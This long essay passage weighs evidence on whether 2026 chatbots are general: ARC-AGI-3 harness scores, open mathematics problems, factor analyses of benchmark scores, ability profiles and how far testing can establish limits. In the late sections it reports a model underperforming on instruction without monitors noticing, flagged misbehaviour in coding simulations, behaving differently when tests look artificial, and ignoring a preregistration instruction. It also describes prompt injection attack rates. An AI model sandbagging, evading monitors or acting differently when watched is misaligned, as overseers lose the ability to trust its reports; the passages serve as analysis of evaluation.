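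Some of this improvement may come from training on similar tasks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. Yet in its written reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the code ARC-AGI uses, so it had probably trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material. The foundation also describes how a developer could exploit such material. A model generates tasks in the same style, solves them, checks the answers automatically and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden tasks would resemble something it had practised. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, by accident or on purpose. Gemini 3's use of the colour code doesn't show how much such training raised its score.

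Systems with few other uses can also solve some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Case and Danger scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks with a program that contains no neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). The winning team in the foundation's 2026 competition announced in *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* that it had reached 91.25 per cent with open-source AI and no internet access. Their developers built these systems with the test in mind. A chatbot's high score is better evidence of generality only if its developers did not prepare it in the same way.

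The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. In one, labelled tu93, the player moves through something like a maze and has to deal with guards and patrols that change position. Players must work out for themselves what the controls do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided games that resembled existing ones or each other. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, and they made the hidden ones harder and gave them different mechanics.

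The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the machine took, and squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the last 5/15.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. Many games had six or more finishers, but an average person would not necessarily finish them all.

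### Results on the third version

The best chatbot model at the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 6.7 per cent of that game's score, so the model made almost no progress. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. By then models had solved six of the 25 public games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

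GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the day of its release, 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model during a test. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve that reasoning and condense the record when it grows too long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, so keeping the record mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each move.

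GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown a similar gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an official score of 7.8 per cent and a score of 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own run, which kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material. The two figures may not come from the same set of games, since OpenAI claims a smaller gain in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a public game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

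*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores on the Standard harness for three later models, but the foundation's own table has higher figures.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | With the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
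| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Different models' scores are comparable only within the same column. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

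But the higher figure seems fair for judging whether a chatbot can handle an unfamiliar task. Chollet rules out software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that every customer can use. The foundation had already seen the effect of tailor-made software. In one game, a harness from researchers at Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, while in another the score was 0.0 with or without it. The adapter lets Astra refer back to its recent reasoning, as human players can, but gives it no such help with the games.

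With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline counts only people who completed the level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people, even in games it could finish, and acknowledges that this was wrong for frontier models. Astra cost much more than people, however. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

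The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result on OpenAI's launch page as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation still declines to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system can do this. The games have rules that always work the same way, and each level has a definite end, unlike much of what people learn to do. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

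A sceptic can add that OpenAI may have trained this skill into Astra too, by generating thousands of games in the style of the public ones for it to practise on. The foundation warns of this in its paper, and hiding the test games does not prevent it. Outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the training data. A system that Tufa Labs entered in the competition scored 72.56 per cent on the hidden games, so people who set out to beat this test can score well on it. Two facts count against the suspicion. The hidden games were deliberately made different from the public ones, and companies with different training methods all made large gains within months. But those companies had all seen the same public games, and the scores alone cannot show how much of Astra's and its rivals' success came from practice.

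### Open problems in mathematics

If a chatbot solves an open problem, the answer cannot have been in its training text, because nobody had found it. But the methods needed to solve the problem may appear there many times.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks of points and lines. The same model scored 7.8 per cent on games that members of the public could finish. Alberto had good reason to find this contrast scandalous, although the model's settings explain part of it.

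A fixed list of problems is more informative than a single success, since it shows the failures as well. The research organisation Epoch AI has a set of 68 open problems called the FrontierMath Erdős set. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of them within the fixed budget, or about 3 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose writers know the answers. Nobody should expect similar rates on the two sets, because mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve the open problems, but Astra's high score on problems with known answers clearly does not carry over to open ones.

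In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, the one behind its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Many include a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as written in Lean, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and valuable. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The number 722 is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the model made. The AGI Society noted in September that Astra had helped to formalise and verify the Navier–Stokes proof, and that independent scrutiny was still to come.

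If even a modest share of these results holds up, chatbots and their close relatives can produce mathematics that no one had written down, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only retrieve what they have read. But the results fit well with a subtler kind of scepticism. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models succeed where they already have broad knowledge of the field and the field supplies an exact check of answers, which training can use as a reward. It argues that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other subject, so a new mathematical result still comes from a familiar kind of work and tells us less about how chatbots would handle unfamiliar kinds.

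The foundation made that argument in the spring, when the best score on its games was half a per cent. Astra has since learned most of them faster than people did. The games give an exact signal of success, but they were meant to require no knowledge of any field. Unless developers had trained their models heavily on similar games, the case for the first condition looks weaker than it did.

### Familiar problems with small changes

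The oldest evidence against the models comes from altering problems they can solve. In an example Mitchell gives in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks like this to problems from a widely used school-level benchmark, and several models did much worse. A pupil who understood the original problem would hardly notice the change, but a system that had learned to match the typical wording of such problems to the typical calculation might well subtract 5.

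Mitchell also describes a test in which GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones. This strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data.

Both findings show that a good score can come from memory or surface cues, but they do not establish that this is still true of the models of late 2026, which have had far more training in reasoning. A fair repeat would need new alterations that no model has seen, because the kiwi problem has been so widely discussed that a new model's training text may well include it along with the explanation. ARC-AGI-3 is a stricter test in one way, because its designers changed the whole task and not just the wording. But it contains no misleading English sentences, so a model could in principle master its games and still fail the kiwi problem. Quattrociocchi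 and colleagues cite medical studies in which small changes to a case disrupted the models' answers, which is a reason to keep checking each subject separately.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, made a broader claim in the autumn of 2025. Mitchell quotes him as saying that the models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and that the problem is very fundamental. He said this before any of the ARC-AGI-3 results in the table. If he meant that people need fewer attempts to master something new, Astra's performance in the games is a counterexample.

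It can also mean that people become competent on much less data over a lifetime, which the games don't disprove. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions only from the first screen onwards. In terms of Chollet's fraction, it measures the experience a player gathers during the game but not the player's prior knowledge, which for Astra includes an enormous amount of text and practice. Human players also arrive with years of experience, but they have read only a tiny part of what a chatbot has. By Chollet's full definition, Astra may therefore still be much less intelligent than the people it beat, and no one has a way to calculate by how much.

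### Learning that does not last

A person who has played fifty of these games would probably start the next one with better habits, but a chatbot with fixed weights starts it the same way it started the first, unless someone gives it its notes from earlier games. Similarly, a chatbot used as an office assistant that works out on Monday how a company files its invoices has to work it out again on Tuesday, unless it can read the answer in a file.

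Developers have partial remedies. One is to give the model a better record of its work on a task. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 competition with a method that keeps everything the model has seen and done in a game and lets the model search it with code. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much a good record can help within one task. Another remedy is to change the model's weights during the test. Competitors did this on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 with test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the examples in the task at hand. It brought the best entry to 53.5 per cent. Companies also retrain their products every few months, and the new training can include what went wrong with the last version.

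These remedies fall short in different ways. Notes help only with what a person or the model has written down, and a skill such as judging a difficult customer's mood is hard to put into notes. Test-time training has worked on small puzzles with clear answers, which are very different from months of mixed experience in a job. With retraining, the developers decide what the next model learns, so it may lack something useful that a user taught the old one. Still, these limits don't show that lasting learning is impossible for systems of this type.

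The first premise of the known-limits argument therefore needs rewording. If it means that chatbots fail on tasks nobody prepared them for, the evidence from 2026 is against it, at least for self-contained tasks with a clear sign of success, though there is doubt about what the models had practised. A defender of the premise can still say, correctly, that the chatbots now on sale do not build up new skills from one task to the next as people do. But that is a claim about memory, and it would also be true of a system that could learn any game within hours but did not retain what it learned.

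## Whether their abilities form one general ability or an uneven collection

A chatbot's abilities may not occur together as a person's do. Nearly every adult who can work out an unfamiliar game can also remember it the next morning, but a chatbot may work out the game just as well and remember nothing. If its abilities are separate in this way, "general" is only a convenient name for a long list of skills. Psychologists have debated the same possibility in people for more than a century, starting from correlations between test scores.

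### Correlated scores and the general factor

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained the pattern.

A small example shows how psychologists measure the strength of such a factor. Many people take three tests, and a psychologist rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely scores spread, and the three tests together have a total of 3. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r, which is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for scores that rise and fall in perfect step. The psychologist looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is called the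 first principal component. The tests are interchangeable here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 3 + 6r, made up of 1 for each test and 2r for each of the three pairs. The weights divide that by 3, which leaves 1 + 2r. The component therefore explains

(1 + 2r) / 3

of the total variance. This is 87 per cent at r = 0.8 and 47 per cent at r = 0.2. Completely unrelated tests would still give 33 per cent, because any one test makes up a third of the total, so 47 per cent is weak evidence of anything shared. With k tests the formula becomes (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

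Krakauer reports in his review that the first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance on human tests. Factors computed from very different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and they predict people's success in education and work. The pattern is well established, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. Others think that abilities strengthen each other as a child develops, as when reading builds the vocabulary that later helps with reasoning. Any of these would produce a first component, so finding one does not show that a single ability exists.

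### The same method across language models

Researchers can run the same calculation with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 per cent of the possible scores were available, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which cover broad knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. The first component explained 90 per cent of the variance in their scores.

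Part of that figure comes from improvement over time, since developers design each new model to beat the old ones at everything. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the calculation. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the component explained 77 per cent of the variance, as the formula gives for five tests.

Earlier studies had mostly found a strong factor too. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance among 591 models. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems. A 2023 study by Burnell and others, however, found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The *ADELE technical blog* describes this conflict as a sign that the choice of models and tests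 was not yet broad enough. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

Krakauer thinks the factor has been weakening. It explained 92 per cent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to companies trying different designs after they had all built larger versions of much the same thing. The figure was lower still, at 64 per cent, for models released since September 2024, but it comes from only four models on four benchmarks, too few for a significance test. He found no statistically reliable second factor in any period. His data do not include models from 2026.

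Krakauer then subtracted the general component to see what was left. Competition mathematics correlated positively with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, but most other pairs correlated negatively. He infers that models improve at some tasks partly at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five tests all correlated equally, removing the first component would leave every pair correlated at −0.25, and the average correlation he found was −0.24. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the two clusters of related tests may be real.

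### What a factor across models can hide

Models' scores on different tests can correlate because the models differ in how much computing power and text went into their training, even if the tests don't measure one general ability. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen were tested on reading, mental arithmetic and the long jump, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three, but that wouldn't mean reading and jumping use the same ability. Adjusting for models' release dates removes only some of the difference in training, since companies release large and small models in the same month.

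Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor often reflects little more than model size. He analysed results from a public leaderboard using a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn influence its scores. This fitted the data better than psychologists' usual method, and no single factor dominated any longer.

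His result weakens the case for a single ability inside the models, but making language models larger has still tended to improve their mathematics, programming and science together. A faster computer, by contrast, makes a chess program better only at chess.

The general factor also doesn't measure how even any one model's abilities are. For example, three hypothetical models might score 20, 40 and 60 in science, 60, 75 and 90 in writing, and 5, 10 and 15 in map reading. The three tests correlate perfectly, so one component explains all of the variance, yet the best model scores 90 in writing and only 15 in map reading. The calculation compares models with each other and ignores their average score on each test. If every model scored zero on a test, that test would have no variance to explain, and the analysis would miss the weakness.

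The Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number, has this weakness too. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index. Two models with the same index should therefore get the same score on every benchmark, and if a model is strong in one field and weak in another, the difference shows up only as scatter around the curves. Because the index assumes a single factor, its steady rise cannot be evidence that one exists.

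The assumption has some support. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, falling only to 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that these figures run high when the models differ widely in age and computing power. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, the spacing of scores on the index comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so ten points need not mean the same gain everywhere on the scale. Small leads also mean little when the uncertainty ranges overlap. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9).

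Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, which cover a wider range of benchmarks than Krakauer's. The first component explains only about half the variance. A second component, of borderline significance, favours models that are good at operating computers and doing office work but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This second component is the "Claudiness" in the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

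Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. The "deep" explanation is that a single ability underlies performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all because customers want them all, using separate data and training for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. When Anthropic concentrated on agents and coding, its models did not become exceptional at mathematics, which Epoch AI treats as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

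If that explanation is right, a chatbot could score well in dozens of fields only because its developers had prepared it for each one, and someone could still call it narrow in a sense. Testing it on an unusual task that no developer had trained it for would help show whether this is the case, but, as with ARC-AGI-3, outsiders rarely know what developers have trained a model on.

### Ten abilities and one total

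A better way to judge evenness is to profile one model at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. Its authors include Marcus, who later rejected Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of correlations between human test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

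The definition has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and the total score is their sum. Each broad ability consists of narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. Graders judge a model using descriptions and sample questions instead of a fixed test, so they can use new questions, but they may also disagree.

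| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

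GPT-5's weakest ability was long-term memory storage, where it scored 0. In the sample questions, a model has to recall the plot of a film it saw last weekend, or apply a format that someone explained earlier in the week. Its next lowest score was 3, for speed. It read, wrote and calculated quickly but scored 0 on the seven other tasks, such as reacting to an image or moving a pointer. In memory retrieval, both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there.

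No one appears to have published a total score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original scores. Some of those scores are surely out of date. For instance, GPT-5 got no credit for adapting to unstated rules, but much of what later models did in the ARC-AGI-3 games was adapt to such rules.

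The score for memory storage depends on which aids a grader allows. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long inputs and searchable notes as "capability contortions", workarounds that use one strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that these become too inefficient and unreliable for work that builds up over days or weeks. A strict grader would not count looking up last week's conversation in a file as remembering it, though a grader who cares only about the answer might give the chatbot several points. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory among the choices that the underlying theory does not settle, along with how to weight the scores and add them up.

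A more basic problem with using a human list is that machines' abilities may divide up differently. The list separates ten abilities because people's scores on them vary somewhat independently. Mitchell adds in The Yale Review that tests for people are written on the assumption that nobody has memorised large parts of the internet. A chatbot may therefore only be recalling a good answer that would show understanding in a student.

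Adding the scores also lets a strength make up for a complete failure. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the totals with averages that give low scores more weight. If a system scores 100 on one ability and 4 on another, the ordinary average is 52. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 20, and the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, is 7.7. Fourati averages over the range of means from the ordinary to the harmonic. GPT-5's score falls from 58 per cent, the total Fourati uses, to 24, and GPT-4's falls from 27 to 7.

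Fourati's figures are a useful warning, but they are not very stable. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores, and its geometric mean would double if that tiny number were a thousand times larger. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves advise reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no lasting memory would still be badly impaired.

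### Jaggedness

Even in a full profile, unevenness within one ability can go unnoticed. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for large differences in performance between tasks that seem similar to people. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks. Someone who can solve advanced algebra problems, for example, can almost certainly do primary-school sums. Mitchell argues that the same can't be assumed of AI systems, which may answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another.

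This can be true even though scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. A high correlation means that a model that does better than others at mathematics will probably also do better at programming. The same model may still solve an olympiad problem and fail a reworded school problem, and its benchmark scores wouldn't reveal this because they average over many questions and don't show which ones it got wrong.

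Mitchell thinks chatbots' abilities are uneven because of how the models learn. People explore the world, want things and care what happens, while a language model is first trained to predict text, so any picture of the world it forms is unlike ours. This is plausible, but her evidence predates the newest models.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, offers more recent but informal evidence. He tried Claude Fable 5.2 shortly before its release in November 2026 and wrote about it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. His working definition of AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He concluded that the model was "almost" there, and called it "Jagged AGI". He found that its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

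In one trial, Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed for this. The model analyzed the code of the keyboard's two control apps to determine how to change the lights and detect turns of the knob, and it wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Mollick asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it built a website covering all 35 major works on Auden's list. Mollick checked the site himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and when he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also interpreted the poems confidently without considering what Auden had written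 about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't identified any of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether the problems came from the model's taste or his own instructions.

He also asked the model for original research. It chose a question about company registration fees and estimated that new registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about as much when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. On first reading, Mollick judged the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

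In the same project, the model also failed to follow an instruction that matters in research, a more ordinary fault that good taste would not have fixed. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means filing the hypothesis and methods publicly before doing the analysis. It kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results.

He asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter for equipment sellers, based on public agendas from 201 local governments. The plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business.

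These trials show what a skilled user can get from the model, but not how often it fails. Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and made no blind comparisons with human work. No person had fully checked the research paper. Still, failing to notice that a website is dull or a paper is far too long is a very different error from wrongly subtracting five small kiwis, and a test with one correct answer per question would not detect the first kind.

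### Whether an uneven system is narrow

People's abilities are uneven too. If one component explains about half the variance in their test scores, the rest can reflect separate strengths and weaknesses, as well as measurement error. One component explains 77 per cent of the variance for Krakauer's models, so by this measure their profiles are more similar than people's, although the tests were too different for a close comparison.

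People's abilities are also uneven, but mostly above a shared minimum. Adults differ widely in mathematics and drawing, yet nearly all of them can remember what they did yesterday and learn their way around a new office. A chatbot can be far better than the average adult at mathematics and still fall below that minimum in memory.

Falling short in one respect doesn't make a mind narrow. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories but still converse, calculate and reason about unfamiliar problems. We would call that person impaired, but we wouldn't compare them to a chess program. The measure Dhar and colleagues propose could give a very jagged system a low value no matter how many subjects the system covered, but the first premise of the known-limits argument is about how many kinds of task a system can do.

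"General but uneven" therefore fits the chatbots of late 2026 better than "narrow". Their unevenness lets a defender of the argument point to more specific weaknesses, such as the lack of lasting memory. But it also casts doubt on the second premise, that developers know their systems' limits from testing. An employer who sees an accounting applicant solve a few sample problems can reasonably assume that she can handle similar ones. A developer can assume less from a sample when a chatbot's abilities are more uneven, so someone has to test it on more of the actual work.

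## Knowing what a system can do without knowing how it works

An employer can judge an accountant by her sample work without knowing how her brain does the sums. Someone who holds the second premise of the known-limits argument can ask why chatbots should be different. Medicine is an even better precedent. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed how it relieves pain. The cognitive scientist Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, lists anaesthesia among the things people understand less well than a toaster oven, yet surgeons rely on it every day. If trials can show that a drug is safe without explaining how it works, tests might also show what a chatbot can do. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, AI companies already test a model "the way you'd test a person", by giving it a task and watching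 what it does.

This reasoning is sound up to a point, and not knowing the mechanism doesn't by itself undermine it. But drug trials work because patients take the drug in much the same way during the trial and afterwards, the body responds to a dose in much the same way from year to year, and the manufacturer keeps selling the same molecule. Hiring works for similar reasons. Even a familiar drug can have unexpected effects when it is used in ways that people haven't studied. Doctors linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from viral infections, only around 1980, after the drug had been sold for eight decades.

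A chatbot is easier to test than a drug or an employee in one way. The weights of a given version stay fixed, so it doesn't tire, and testers can run it as often as they can afford. But its abilities are uneven, and users make requests that no tester thought of. The product also changes quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, came out with the model on 3 September. By 29 September it had a new appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI also warns in the card that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A drug company that changed its molecule or delivery method every few weeks would have to keep repeating its trials.

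### Capability, reliability and propensity

Whether testing is enough also depends on what the tester wants to find out. Capability is the best a system can do, reliability is how often it performs at that level, and propensity is what it tends to do when several options are open to it.

A single success proves that a system has a capability, provided it didn't find the answer somewhere or cheat, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one, because the tester may have used the wrong prompt or tools. Someone who saw only the lower of GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, would have underrated the model. A model can also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

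This asymmetry is a problem for the second premise, because the known-limits argument requires knowing what chatbots can't do. Testers can keep finding new things that chatbots can do, but they can't permanently rule anything out. Repeated failure is evidence of a limit, especially after skilled people have tried hard with good tools, but it is never as conclusive as a success.

Reliability is a matter of counting, and statisticians have a simple rule for the most encouraging case, in which the tester sees no failures at all. Suppose a chatbot fails on a fraction p of requests. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester can ask how large p could be before a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke, which means solving

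(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three". After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A chatbot with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The tester would need about three million trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a million uses.

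Whether 0.3 per cent is good enough depends on the failure. It would be acceptable for restaurant tips, but not for an agent that can delete a company's records. OpenAI ran Astra on a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, a large number for such a test. If there had been no serious failures, the limit would have been about one in 18,000 tasks. But Astra did receive flags for more serious misbehaviour, roughly half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is therefore good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on work like this, but it doesn't show that serious misbehaviour is extremely rare.

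The rule also requires independent trials. If a tester writes ten questions and rewords each a hundred times, the 1,000 results may provide little more information than ten. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the rule applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose that 2 per cent of real requests are of a kind the testers never included, and that the chatbot fails on half of these. It will then fail on 1 per cent of all requests, even if it never fails on anything else. More testing of the same kind won't reveal these failures, however many trials are run.

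Developers know about the problem. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns in the system card that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Six days after publishing the card, it added a note that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

The gap between tests and use is widest when someone is looking for failures. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. In OpenAI's tests, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with Astra, which cut the attacker's success rate from about 1 in 27 to about 1 in 480. But an attacker can keep trying, and if the attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 against Astra would have about an 88 per cent chance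 of succeeding at least once.

Propensity is the hardest of the three to test. A pill's chemistry is the same in a trial as at home, but a chatbot's output depends on everything in its input, including any sign that the situation is artificial, so it may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. People do this too, which is why employers ask for references as well as holding interviews. If a model answers honestly in a thousand tests, that is evidence about its honesty in situations that look like tests. It is hard to tell from its answers alone how far that honesty carries over to ordinary use.

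### What "nobody knows why" means

When people say that nobody knows why a chatbot gave a particular answer, they mean that nobody can explain the answer, even though the chatbot's makers can inspect its machinery. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers can read every weight in a network and record what each component does in response to a prompt. This is more detail than neuroscientists can get from a brain. But the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", and nobody can use them to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt without running it.

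Some scholars think this kind of talk makes neural networks sound more mysterious than they are. Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel argue in a preprint that we do understand these networks, because people designed their structure and chose the function the networks should approximate. They point out that each unit does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of an outcome. They ask why understanding one unit shouldn't amount to understanding thousands.

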